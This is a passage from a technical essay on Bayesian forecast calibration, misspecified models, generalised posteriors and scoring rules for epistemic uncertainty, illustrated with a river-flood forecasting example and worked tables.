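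Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no prior can guarantee calibration on every possible sequence. His counterexample lets the chance of rain depend on the forecast. Whenever the forecaster gives a chance of 50% or less, the true chance is 50 percentage points higher, and whenever she gives more than 50%, the true chance is lower than her forecast. It then rains on 80% of the days to which she gave 30%. Rivers don't respond to forecasts in this way, so the engineer has little to fear from this example, but it does rule out a prior that works whatever the world is like. (A forecaster who picks her forecasts partly at random can be calibrated on any sequence, but her forecasts then no longer come from a posterior.)

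The certainty also depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, review theorems on forecasters who don't learn the outcomes as they go. If the order of a set of events makes no difference to such a forecaster, she expects to be well calibrated on them only when she regards them as independent.

Suppose the engineer must use her interval from the first four records for every future year. Any error in her estimate of θ would then affect every forecast. She still expects 95% coverage on average, but she knows that coverage would be 96% if her estimate were exactly right, and she gives about a 5% chance that it will be 91% or less. In this case, her own beliefs imply that she might be miscalibrated.

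Philosophers have debated whether it is rational to be so certain. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) argues that it is not ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* (Weatherson 2015) summarises the argument as being that there are problems no rational method seems likely to get right, yet a Bayesian must be certain in advance that she will.

There are at least three replies:

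- Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, points out that the argument fails if rationality doesn't require countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Without this rule, a Bayesian can consistently doubt that her opinions will converge to the truth.
- Weatherson accepts the argument against people who have one exact probability for everything, but not against those whose opinion is a whole set of distributions. The price for our purposes is that such a person has no single posterior predictive quantile to report.
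- Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reject Belot's standard of modesty because it requires extreme opinions of its own, for example about how observed frequencies behave in the long run. They think modesty means that people with rival opinions let new facts settle their disputes.

By the standard of Cisewski and colleagues, the engineer is modest, because she and her colleague move closer to agreement as the records come in. Yet after four records, the upper quantile she reports is almost a metre too low. All sides of this debate are concerned with what happens after unlimited evidence, which has little bearing on her first few forecasts.

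Some subjectivists reject long-run frequency as a test altogether. *The calibration question* (1984) argues that limiting frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event. It redefines good calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion, and by that definition every coherent person is well calibrated. The position is consistent, but it doesn't help a town council decide which of two coherent engineers to hire.

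### Coverage whatever the parameter is

Frequentists instead apply the coverage standard at every value of θ. The flat-prior interval meets this standard, but the engineer's interval does not, because its coverage falls from 96% at θ = 0 to 71% at θ = 3.

A forecaster can use such a guarantee without having a prior. *Confidence as Forecast* (Lee, 2026) asks what probability a statistician should give that a 95% confidence interval contains the parameter, if a strictly proper rule scores the answer. Jerzy Neyman, who invented these intervals, refused to give any probability once the interval was known. Lee shows that the best constant answer is 95%, whatever θ is. The same reasoning applies to the flat-prior interval for the next peak, but for the engineer's own interval, no single number is right for every θ.

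The flat prior works because its forecast gives the exact distribution of the next peak minus the average of the records, whatever θ is. Statisticians call a prior "probability matching" if its predictive quantiles have the right coverage for every θ.

A flat prior also gives the right width for an interval for θ itself. Alexopoulos and Demiris (2025), in *On robust Bayesian causal inference*, consider posteriors that count each record as more or less than one record. They prove that, in a normal model with known variance and a flat prior, counting each record exactly once minimizes the expected score under the true mean. Their score is the interval score plus the squared error of the posterior mean.

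Other models need other matching priors. *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors* (Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson, 2025) reviews a theorem for models in which shifting or rescaling the data can turn any distribution in the family into any other in exactly one way. Each of these models has a "right Haar prior" whose predictive quantiles have exactly the right coverage for every parameter value. This prior is flat for an unknown mean and proportional to 1/σ for an unknown standard deviation σ, whether or not the mean is also unknown. If the engineer also did not know the yearly variation and estimated it as 1 metre from her four records, the matching 95% interval would be the average ± 3.56 metres instead of ± 2.19.

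### When coverage and loss disagree

The waiting time between floods gives a case that we can work out exactly. Suppose waiting times are exponential with an unknown rate λ, the last ten add up to s, and we want a level that the next one has only a 1% chance of exceeding. Consider reports of the form c × s. For a given s, the next waiting time exceeds the report with probability e^(−λcs). Averaged over the possible values of s, this is

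(1 + c)^(−10),

which doesn't depend on λ. The plug-in forecast has c = 0.461, so waiting times exceed it 2.3% of the time, more than twice as often as they should. The matching prior gives c = 0.585, for which the probability is exactly 1%.

On average, this report is 27% higher than the true 99% quantile. Jewson and colleagues accept this kind of bias in estimates for weather extremes because users need to know how often future events will exceed the stated level.

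But correct coverage does not guarantee the lowest quantile loss. With λ = 1, the expected loss of reporting c × s at level 0.99 is 0.01(10c − 1) + (1 + c)^(−10).

| Report | c | How often waiting times exceed it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.461 | 2.3% | 0.0587 |
| Matching prior, proportional to 1/λ | 0.585 | 1.0% | 0.0585 |
| Prior flat in λ | 0.520 | 1.5% | 0.0572 |

The matching prior scores barely better than the plug-in forecast, and the prior flat in λ gives the forecast with the lowest loss among all multiples of s. These comparisons hold for every λ, since changing λ rescales all three losses by the same factor. Coverage weights every sample equally, but quantile loss is measured in units of time, so it gives more weight to samples with a large s, where the reports are high. A judge who counts exceedances and a judge who averages quantile loss would therefore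 prefer different priors, even though both average over the same true distribution. In the normal example with known variance, both judges prefer the flat prior.

### Calibrating priors for extreme weather

Jewson and colleagues apply matching priors to studies that estimate how rare a heatwave or storm was. These studies often fit a distribution to yearly maxima by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. They then make plug-in forecasts from those parameters. A 200-year level should have a 1 in 200 chance of being exceeded each year. Jewson and colleagues simulated many sets of 50 yearly values from known distributions and calculated how often new values would exceed the stated levels.

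| Stated return period (years) | Actual, normal distribution | Actual, generalised extreme value distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 36 |
| 100 | 74 | 59 |
| 150 | 106 | 76 |
| 200 | 135 | 89 |

The generalised extreme value distribution is the standard choice for yearly maxima. It has a shape parameter as well as a location and a scale, and shifting or rescaling the data doesn't change the shape. The distribution therefore has no right Haar prior, so Jewson and colleagues searched for a good prior by trial and error. The best was flat in the shape and proportional to 1/σ in the scale σ. Coverage with this prior was nearly perfect for 100 yearly values but worse for 25.

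Jeffreys' prior, a standard objective prior, did worse than maximum likelihood in Jewson and colleagues' main test. So a prior chosen by a respected general rule can still give poor coverage. Jewson and colleagues call priors chosen for their coverage "calibrating priors", whether the coverage matches the stated probability exactly or approximately.

The choice makes a practical difference. Jewson and colleagues used 122 years of temperatures to estimate how rare the 2018 heatwave at De Bilt in the Netherlands would be in the climate of 2022. Maximum likelihood with the generalised extreme value distribution gave a return period of 90 years. Their three preferred models, all with calibrating priors, gave between 34 and 52 years.

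*Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (Jewson, 2025) extends the simulations to 18 models and to samples of 5 to 200 values. With ten values from one extreme value distribution, events with a 1 in 500 chance under maximum likelihood actually had a chance between 1 in 20 and 1 in 15. Calibrating priors reduced such errors, but large errors remained in samples of 10 to 30 values for events rarer than 1 in 10. Maximum likelihood's errors also grew when the model included a trend, because there were more parameters to estimate.

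All of this assumes that the fitted family contains the true distribution. Using the matching prior also means giving up real knowledge. Jewson and colleagues say that a subjective prior may give more accurate predictions if genuine prior information is available, especially for parameters that are hard to estimate, such as the shape. If the engineer's formula is good, her own prior has a lower expected loss than the matching one. Whether she should use it depends on how well the formula has done on other rivers, which she can check.

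### Priors that people choose for convenience

Many priors in machine learning don't express anyone's considered opinion and weren't designed for coverage. Azizi and colleagues point out that a perfect prior and exact computation would in theory give well-calibrated uncertainty, but that in practice the balance between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be badly wrong. For example, if the user of a Gaussian process, the prior over smooth curves from the previous section, sets the scale of the curves or of the noise wrongly, the posterior will be wrong too, even if the computation is exact.

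Users therefore often tune these scales to the data. Suppose the engineer did this with her four records, which averaged 2. The prior standard deviation that makes this average most probable is 1.94, nearly four times her original 0.5. Her interval would then be −0.30 to 4.05, much closer to the true quantiles of 0.04 and 3.96 than her original report. But she would have used the same four records twice, to choose the prior and then to update it, and the interval would not follow from what she believed before seeing them.

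In Bayesian neural networks, the prior is a distribution over the network's weights, often with each weight drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Nobody has an opinion about a single weight among millions. The prior over weights matters because it implies a prior over the network's forecasts, which users may never have examined. Azizi and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that such priors can be so poor that some rough approximations to the posterior give better uncertainty estimates than the exact posterior.

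Wenzel and colleagues found in 2020 that networks forecast better after the researchers artificially sharpened the posterior. The prior may not be the only cause, since Izmailov and colleagues reported in 2021 that the effect came largely from data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image.

Azizi and colleagues recommend taking an already trained Bayesian network and rescaling its epistemic and aleatoric margins on held-out data, as CLEAR does. This can correct the width of an interval but not its centre. Suppose the engineer's formula were 2 metres too low on every river in the region. Using held-out peaks, she would widen her margin from 2.08 to 2.70 metres, which would restore 95% coverage. But her intervals would still be centred a metre too low on average, and they would be 5.4 metres wide, compared with 4.4 for the flat prior. Their quantile loss, averaged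 over the two ends, would fall from 0.091 to 0.078, still well above the flat prior's 0.065.

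## When the model is wrong: uncertainty that shrinks while the error stays

The engineer who trusted the regional formula too much would eventually have made good forecasts, because her prior gave some probability to every possible θ. A misspecified model leaves out the true distribution. More records then make a forecaster surer of which candidate fits best, even though none of the candidates is the true distribution.

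### Where the posterior ends up

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where the posterior goes in this case. Suppose outcomes have density g, and the model's candidates have densities f_θ. The result depends on each candidate's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which is its excess log loss:

D(g ‖ f_θ) = ∫ g(y) ln(g(y)/f_θ(y)) dy.

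For each outcome y, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of candidate θ₁ over candidate θ₂ by f_θ₁(y)/f_θ₂(y). After n outcomes, the logarithm of the odds is therefore

ln(prior odds) + Σ ln(f_θ₁(yᵢ)/f_θ₂(yᵢ)).

By the law of large numbers, the average term in the sum approaches D(g ‖ f_θ₂) − D(g ‖ f_θ₁). If θ₁ has the smaller divergence, its posterior odds against θ₂ grow roughly exponentially with n, while the prior odds stay fixed. The prior still matters if it gives a candidate zero probability, because no amount of data can then raise that candidate's posterior probability above zero.

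Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest divergence, a set that Berk (1970) calls the asymptotic carrier in *Consistency a Posteriori*. The paper also gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single candidate, and shows that a class of models including the normal is well behaved. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the theory to models with infinitely many parameters and gives conditions that determine how fast the posterior concentrates.

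The carrier can also contain several candidates, and Berk shows that the posterior then need not converge. Suppose the engineer's model allows only two mean peaks, 4 and 6 metres, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the true mean is 5. Both candidates have a divergence of 0.5. Each record y adds 2(y − 5) to the log odds of 6 over 4. This amount is as likely to be positive as negative, so the log odds follow a random walk whose typical distance from zero keeps growing.

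After 100 records, there is an 82% chance that she is more than 99% sure of one of the two means. If she is sure of 4, she reports 5.96 as her 97.5% quantile, but 17% of peaks exceed it. Later records will eventually make her just as sure of 6, then of 4 again, and she will keep switching indefinitely.

### A normal model for skewed peaks

More often, a single candidate is closest to the true distribution. Suppose the peaks, measured in metres above the river's ordinary level, follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so small peaks are common, large ones are rare, and none falls below zero. The engineer assumes that they are normal with unknown mean and standard deviation.

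The expected log loss of a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation s is

ln s + ½ ln(2π) + [1 + (1 − m)²]/(2s²),

because the true mean and variance are both 1. It is lowest at m = 1 and s = 1, so her posterior concentrates there. The next table shows her reports if she uses the matching prior 1/σ and her records happen to have an average and a standard deviation of exactly 1.

| Records | 95% interval for the mean | Reported 97.5% quantile | Actual chance of a higher peak |
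|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 ± 1.59 | 4.56 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1 ± 0.72 | 3.37 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 1 ± 0.20 | 2.99 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 1 ± 0.06 | 2.96 | 5.2% |

The true quantile is 3.69 metres. With four records, she reports a level well above it because she allows for not knowing the mean and standard deviation. As more records come in, that allowance shrinks, and her report settles 73 centimetres too low. By then she has almost no epistemic uncertainty about the parameters, but peaks exceed her reported level twice as often as she says.

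In the limit, her expected quantile loss at this level is 0.1008, compared with 0.0922 for the true quantile. More data will not remove this excess of 0.0086. At the 2.5% level, she reports −0.96 metres when the true quantile is 0.03, and her expected loss is twice what it would be if she reported the true quantile.

Her interval from −0.96 to 2.96 still contains 94.8% of peaks. A judge who only counted hits would find almost nothing wrong, even though every miss is above the interval. Counting the high misses separately would expose the problem, because 1,000 records would contain about 52 when she expected 25, a discrepancy of more than five standard deviations. Updating her posterior cannot correct this, because every other normal distribution has a higher expected log loss than the one she already has.

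### The choice of score begins to matter

All strictly proper scores lead to the same forecast when the model is correct and there is enough data, but they can lead to different ones when the model is wrong. The next table gives the normal distributions that minimise three expected losses for the exponential peaks. The quantile loss is the average over the engineer's two levels, 2.5% and 97.5%.

| Loss minimised | Mean | Standard deviation | 97.5% quantile | Chance of a higher peak | Excess log loss | Excess CRPS | Excess quantile loss |
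|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.96 | 5.2% | 0.419 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| CRPS | 0.85 | 0.79 | 2.39 | 9.2% | 0.507 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Quantile loss | 1.86 | 0.93 | 3.69 | 2.5% | 0.844 | 0.306 | 0 |

The normal distribution fitted by quantile loss gets both of the engineer's quantiles exactly right, since its two parameters can match any two quantiles. But it fits the rest of the distribution of river peaks very poorly. Its median is 1.86 metres, and 84% of peaks are lower than that.

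The narrow CRPS fit is typical and relates to the asymmetric penalties discussed earlier. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that fitting by CRPS tends to give less dispersed forecasts than maximum likelihood, which minimises log loss.

They also show that the best-scoring forecast in a wrong family can be miscalibrated even when the family contains a calibrated one. They simulated 100,000 outcomes and mixed two imperfect forecasts, one calibrated overall and the other calibrated for high outcomes. Log loss was lowest, at 1.52, with a weight of 0.72 on the forecast calibrated overall. Alone, the two forecasts scored 1.53 and 1.58. The best-scoring mixture was calibrated neither overall nor for high outcomes.

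Wessel and colleagues then studied three-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. A truncated normal model trained on CRPS was well calibrated overall, but its upper tail was too light above 12.5 metres a second, a speed that about 2.5% of observations exceeded. Two models that used neural networks were more flexible but also did poorly in the tail.

When the forecasters added a penalty for tail miscalibration to the truncated normal's training loss, its tail miscalibration fell by 65%, but its overall miscalibration, which had been small, rose by 187%, and its CRPS rose by 5%. Giving extra weight to the part of CRPS above the threshold instead cut tail miscalibration by 45%, raised overall miscalibration by 14%, and barely changed CRPS. No setting could make a truncated normal accurate everywhere, so the forecasters had to choose which errors to prioritize.

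### A good log loss from bad regressions

Berk's theory describes the posterior's limit, but the posterior can converge slowly and behave strangely before reaching it. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) gives an example in ordinary regression.

The simulated outcome was 0.1 times the sum of four predictors, plus normal noise. The Bayesian procedure averaged over models that used the first 0 to 50 predictors in a fixed order, and every model assumed that the noise had constant variance. In one experiment it did, with variance 1/40. In the other, a coin toss decided whether each data point had noise of variance 1/20 or was an "easy" point, with all predictors and the outcome exactly zero. The average variance was still 1/40, and the models still contained the true regression function. Each experiment had 30 runs.

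With constant noise, standard Bayes did very well. With the easy points added, it chose models with far too many predictors, had large squared errors, and underestimated them. It recovered only slowly as the data grew. With 100 predictors allowed, recovery took much longer, although the extra predictors had made almost no difference in the correctly specified experiment. The researchers think it might never recover with unlimited predictors, but they have not proved this.

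The posterior predictive distribution averages the forecasts of many bad regressions. At an easy point every coefficient is multiplied by zero, so disagreement about the coefficients widens the forecast only at the other points. The mixture can therefore be narrow at the easy points and wide elsewhere, which no single candidate can be. Because half the data are easy points, the mixture has an excellent log loss even though its central forecasts are poor.

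In one run, after about 90 points, the mixture's total log loss was more than 30 units lower than the best single candidate's. If the model and prior had been right, the chance of this would have been less than e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen call the effect hypercompression, because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data.

Even the best candidate would not have given the engineer reliable 95% intervals. It has the right regression function, and its variance of 1/40 matches its average squared error. But its 95% intervals cover all of the easy points and only 83% of the others, for an average of 92%.

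### Giving the data less weight, or a different score

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, so that each record counts as a fraction of a record. Their SafeBayes method chooses η by going through the data in order:

1. For each of 25 values of η, from 1 down to 1/256, compute the posterior from the records so far.
2. Draw a candidate at random from that posterior, and find its expected log loss on the next record.
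3. Add up these losses over all the records, and choose the η with the lowest total.

Scoring individual candidates instead of their average removes the reward for mixing bad ones. If η is small enough, the posterior concentrates on the candidate closest to the truth, though more slowly than usual. In the experiments, SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes when the data included the easy points and only slightly worse when they didn't. The usual Bayesian methods for choosing η failed. Grünwald and van Ommen cite a preliminary report in which standard Bayes overfitted daily temperatures in Seattle and air pollution in London, and SafeBayes did substantially better.

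This repair doesn't help with the engineer's skewed peaks. Her posterior already converges to the closest normal distribution, and it would converge to the same one with any positive η.

To change the destination, she can replace the log loss in Bayes' theorem with another score. The weight of each candidate is then proportional to

prior(θ) × exp(−η Σ S(F_θ, yᵢ)).

Statisticians call this a Gibbs posterior or generalised posterior. With log loss and η = 1, it is the ordinary posterior. Under suitable conditions, it concentrates on the candidate with the lowest expected score. The engineer would end up reporting 2.39 metres with CRPS, which is worse than before, and 3.69 metres with the interval score.

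The weights no longer measure how probable each candidate is, and somebody has to choose η. If the engineer switches from metres to centimetres, log loss changes only by a constant, but CRPS becomes 100 times larger. With the same η, her posterior would then be far more concentrated, although she had learned nothing.

*Prequential posteriors* (Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to time series. Its posterior adds up the scores of successive forecasts, each based only on earlier observations. It doesn't need a formula for the likelihood, so it works with neural networks that only simulate outcomes.

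They prove that, under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the parameter with the lowest average expected loss one step ahead, given the history so far. Conditioning on the history can change which parameter is best. Suppose every observation is the sum of fresh noise and a shared offset, drawn once from a distribution centred on zero. Before the offset is drawn, the best constant forecast under squared error is zero. Given the history, the best constant forecast is the offset, and the average of the observations converges to it.

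Sinha Roy and colleagues tested the method on Lorenz 96, a simulated system that imitates the atmosphere. Their network had 4,442 parameters, and they updated its posterior after every 100 observations. They compared it with an ensemble Kalman filter, a standard forecasting method, whose model left out the system's fast variables. The network started badly but eventually overtook the filter, whose accuracy did not improve. Because the two methods used different models, this result shows the value of a flexible model more than the value of the new posterior. On European weather data, calibration and accuracy improved as they added years of training data. The sampler omits a correction step to save time, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the posteriors they computed.

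Like Berk's posterior, the prequential posterior ends up certain of one parameter. It has only changed the sense in which that parameter is best.

### Scoring the average

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, want the uncertainty to remain if no single candidate can explain the data. They look for a set of weights Q over the candidates, and write P_Q for the average of the candidates' distributions under those weights. A Gibbs posterior minimises

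(λ/n) Σ ∫ S(P_θ, yᵢ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q ‖ prior),

and the predictively oriented posterior minimises

(λ/n) Σ S(P_Q, yᵢ) + KL(Q ‖ prior).

Here λ controls how much the data count, and the last term keeps Q close to the prior. The first formula averages the candidates' scores, so as n and λ grow, the optimal Q puts all its weight on the best candidate. The second formula scores the average forecast, which may be better than any single candidate.

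In the river example with two possible means, an equal mixture of the candidates at 4 and 6 has a divergence of 0.125 from the truth, compared with 0.5 for either candidate alone. The predictively oriented posterior based on log loss would therefore settle on equal weights. The engineer would report 7.65 as her 97.5% quantile, which is too cautious because the true quantile is 6.96. Her expected loss would still be lower, at 0.067, than if she were sure of 4 (0.114) or sure of 6 (0.074). For the skewed peaks, mixtures of normals with different means and standard deviations can come as close as she likes to the exponential distribution.

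McLatchie and colleagues prove three results for large samples, under regularity conditions. If the model is correct, their forecasts do about as well as those of the Gibbs posterior built from the same score. If some average of candidates beats every individual candidate, their forecasts have a strictly lower expected loss than the Gibbs posterior's. If some average matches the truth exactly, their forecasts converge to the truth, and their prediction sets have the right coverage in the limit. McLatchie and colleagues do not guarantee this coverage without an exact match.

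In SafeBayes, Grünwald and van Ommen stop the posterior from exploiting mixtures because they want a good regression function and an honest estimate of its squared error, whereas McLatchie and colleagues deliberately exploit mixtures to get a good forecast distribution. The remaining spread in Q is not epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense, because more data would not reduce it.

The largest test used data on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars to predict redshift, which is strongly skewed, with a 21-parameter regression. Standard Bayesian intervals with stated levels above 90% contained too few outcomes. The predictively oriented method's intervals had much better coverage, and its log loss on held-out data was lower.

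The weights are harder to interpret than the forecasts. McLatchie and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to 5,988 golf putts to model the chance of success at each distance. Their posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, which they read as a sign of two groups of golfers. But each putt either succeeds or fails, so the score depends only on the average chance of success at each distance. A single group whose success rate did not follow a logistic curve could produce the same two peaks.

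In a study of 506 areas of Boston, the posterior again had two peaks where the Gibbs posterior had one, and predicted better than the Gibbs posterior. It picked up a cluster of expensive areas that arose because house values in the data were capped at $50,000. Capturing this cluster helps to predict the recorded values, but is of little use for understanding the housing market.

McLatchie and colleagues say the method requires heavy computation and, in its simple form, is infeasible for models with many parameters. They also acknowledge that it is not a coherent belief update. A Bayesian can combine yesterday's posterior with today's record and discard the old data, but this method has no simple rule for doing so.

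### Preparing for the worst

Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, change the decision rule. For every parameter value θ, the model implies a distribution Q_θ for the data, but the data may really follow some other distribution P. They evaluate a rule with loss L by

max over θ and P of { E_P[L] − λ KL(P ‖ Q_θ) }.

An imaginary opponent picks the worst distribution, subject to a penalty for departing from the model. A small weight λ on this penalty means that the decision maker has little trust in the model. For a given θ, the worst case equals λ ln E_Q[exp(L/λ)], so distrusting the model is equivalent to trusting it but exaggerating large losses. The researcher can also limit the opponent to distributions that satisfy the parts of the model she trusts.

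The criterion gives an upper bound on expected loss that rises with the distance between P and the model. Andrews and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any estimator can do by this criterion in large samples, and find estimators that reach it. These estimators are Bayes rules with a flat prior and an adjusted likelihood. Ordinary maximum likelihood is already optimal under squared error when the opponent is unconstrained. Andrews and colleagues illustrate the theory with a randomised trial but report no experiments.

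Their theorems concern estimates of a parameter, but the engineer can apply the same criterion to her forecast. Suppose she has enough records to settle on the normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. With λ = 1, she would raise her 97.5% quantile from 2.96 to 3.11. With λ = 0.27, she would reach the true value of 3.69, but the criterion gives her no reason to choose that value of λ. The same λ would also lower her 2.5% quantile from −0.96 to −1.69, further from the true value of 0.03, because the criterion widens her interval in both directions and both ends needed to move up.

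### Belief or instrument?

If the engineer is certain that peaks are normally distributed, 2.96 metres is her honest report, and she has to regard the 52 high peaks as bad luck, which few engineers would do. If she would raise her report after seeing them, she already had doubts that the normal model left out.

The Bayesian remedy is to put those doubts into the model, for example by including skewed distributions with a small prior probability. The data could then resolve them, as they did when she doubted the regional formula. But she can only include alternatives she has thought of and can compute. The repairs are for people who know their model is wrong but cannot write down a better one.

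None of the repaired posteriors gives the probability that a candidate is true, but a forecast made from one can still be honest. The belief standard applies to the engineer's report about the next peak, and she may form her opinion by any method, including adjustment on held-out data. If a predictively oriented posterior gives 3.69 and she would bet on that number after looking at the records, it is her belief.

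Savage pointed out that an ideal subject gives the same answers under every proper score, and this offers a way to tell the difference. When some average of the candidates matches the truth, predictively oriented posteriors built from different strictly proper scores converge to the same forecast, and she can adopt it as her opinion whatever the question. A Gibbs posterior built from the interval score gives her the right 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, and she can report both honestly if she believes them. But if the town council asks her for the median peak, the same posterior will give 1.86 metres, which is higher than most of her records.

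## What a quantile report cannot reveal, and forecasters the argument leaves out

If the engineer's model and prior are both sound, her two quantiles, 2.81 and 7.19 metres, describe her total predictive uncertainty about next spring's peak. They do not show how much of that uncertainty comes from ignorance, and no score on that one peak can give her a reason to report that share.

### Two forecasters with the same report

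The engineer is unsure of the mean peak, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Suppose a hydrologist is sure that the mean is 5 metres and the standard deviation is 1.118 metres. Both have the same predictive distribution, with variance 1.25, so they give the same report and expect the same quantile loss, 0.065 at each level. Switching to CRPS or log loss, or asking for the whole distribution, would not tell them apart, because the expected score of any report depends only on the forecaster's predictive distribution.

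The engineer and the hydrologist would still give the town council different advice about buying a longer record. Learning the mean would reduce the engineer's expected loss by 0.007, to 0.058. The hydrologist thinks she has nothing to learn from a longer record.

Raiffa and Schlaifer call that gain the value of perfect information. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) uses the same gain to define epistemic uncertainty for any proper score. Total uncertainty is the expected loss of the best report, aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss if the forecaster learned the true distribution before reporting, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two.

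The share of expected loss that comes from ignorance depends on the score. For the engineer, it is about a tenth under quantile loss but a fifth under squared error (0.25 out of 1.25). It can also be zero. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 90% of the time, and a forecaster only has to guess the next flip. She should guess heads in both cases, so learning which coin she has would not reduce her expected loss.

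Whether the council needs the split depends on what it wants to decide. In classification problems, Hofman and colleagues find that total uncertainty, ideally measured with the loss used to judge the predictions, is the right guide to which predictions to withhold. A measure of epistemic uncertainty worked best for choosing which new cases to label. The council therefore doesn't need the split to decide how high to build a wall for next spring, but does need it to decide whether to pay for more records.

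### Scoring a belief about the distribution

The council could ask the engineer for her posterior for θ and score that against the next peak. Machine-learning researchers have tried something similar, minimising a loss on observed outcomes to train a network that outputs a second-order distribution. Such a distribution assigns probabilities to the possible distributions of the outcome. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that the losses proposed for this purpose do not reward a faithful report of epistemic uncertainty.

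Many of these losses have the form

E_{p∼Q}[L(p, y)] + λ KL(Q ‖ uniform),

where Q is the reported second-order distribution, L is an ordinary proper score, and λ sets the size of a penalty for departing from the uniform distribution.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives the next flip of a coin a probability m of heads. Let p be the coin's chance of heads, and let L be the Brier score (p − y)². If λ is 0, spreading Q around m only adds the variance of Q to her expected loss, so her best report is certainty that p = m. Someone who has never seen the coin and someone who has seen 500 heads in 1,000 flips should therefore both claim to be certain that it is fair.

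With a positive λ, the best Q is proportional to exp(−(p − m)²/λ), which is a normal distribution with variance λ/2, cut off at 0 and 1. If λ is 0.02, both forecasters should report a standard deviation of 0.1. The designer of the loss sets that spread by choosing λ, and it stays the same however many flips the forecaster sees. A Bayesian posterior, by contrast, narrows because it minimises the total log loss over all n records plus a single penalty for departing from the prior, so the penalty per record falls as 1/n.

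Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, ask whether any loss on single outcomes could do better. A forecaster with belief Q who reports R expects the loss

S(R, Q) = E_{p∼Q} E_{Y∼p}[L₂(R, Y)],

where L₂(R, y) is the loss for reporting the second-order distribution R when y occurs. Honest reporting is best if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(R, Q) for every R and Q.

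As in the main proof, averaging over p first leaves the expectation of L₂(R, Y) under the predictive distribution, so the engineer and the hydrologist expect the same loss from every R. Under a strictly proper score, each would expect a strictly lower loss from reporting her own belief than from reporting the other's. That is impossible if they agree about the expected loss of both reports, so no second-order score on single outcomes is strictly proper.

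Bengs and colleagues claim something stronger, that under certain conditions a second-order score can't even be proper. For a yes-or-no event, there are two sets of conditions:

- The loss is almost continuous in the report, and it is lower exactly when the report's average probability for the actual outcome is higher.
- Some report has a lower loss than another for an outcome to which it gives a lower average probability, and an inequality holds between their losses on the other outcome. Together these mean that it has the lower loss whatever happens, so nobody would choose the other report.

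The result for the first set is wrong as stated. One counterexample is the Brier score of the report's average probability of "yes", ignoring everything else about the report. This loss is continuous, and it is lower exactly when the average probability for the actual outcome is higher. It is also proper, because an honest report gives the right average, which minimises the expected loss. The published proof chooses a belief whose average probability lies below a bound, but the bound depends on the belief. For this loss the bound is always half the average, so no such belief exists. The version for numerical outcomes has the same gap, and the squared error of the reported mean is a counterexample.

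In a later talk, Hüllermeier states the theorem without conditions, which is too strong for the same reason. The argument from identical expected losses still holds and is enough for the engineer's case. A proper second-order score can exist, but it must leave her indifferent between reporting her own belief and reporting the hydrologist's.

Bengs and colleagues trace the difficulty to comparing a distribution over distributions with a single outcome. A direct test would need observations of the true distribution, which they say cannot exist even in principle. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty must be Bayesian and needs a prior. For the river, though, a long record comes close to providing that observation. The average of 100 more peaks would usually be within 0.2 metres of θ, so the council could score the engineer's posterior against that average.

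### Forecasting two outcomes together

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) shows that two outcomes from the same source are enough to recover some of the missing information. It compares a forecaster who knows that a coin is fair with one who knows that a coin is biased but not in which direction. Suppose the biased coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the second forecaster thinks the two rates are equally likely.

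| Event | Probability, coin known to be fair | Probability, bias unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one flip | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heads on both of two flips | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Heads on the second flip after heads on the first | 0.50 | 0.82 |

If the council applies log loss to the joint forecast of both flips, the second forecaster expects a loss of 1.16 if she reports honestly and 1.39 if she pretends to know that the coin is fair. On a single flip, she would expect a loss of 0.69 either way.

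Her joint forecast also shows how unsure she is. For independent flips of a coin with an unknown chance of heads θ, her probability of two heads is her average of θ². Subtracting the square of her average θ gives the variance of θ, here 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. This matches the squared distance between her forecast and the true chance of heads, which is 0.4² for either biased coin.

Johnson and colleagues compare this to cheating on an exam. A student who knows the answer gains nothing by looking at someone else's. If seeing one flip changes a forecaster's probability for the next flip of the same coin, she didn't know the coin's bias, and the size of the change measures how much she didn't know.

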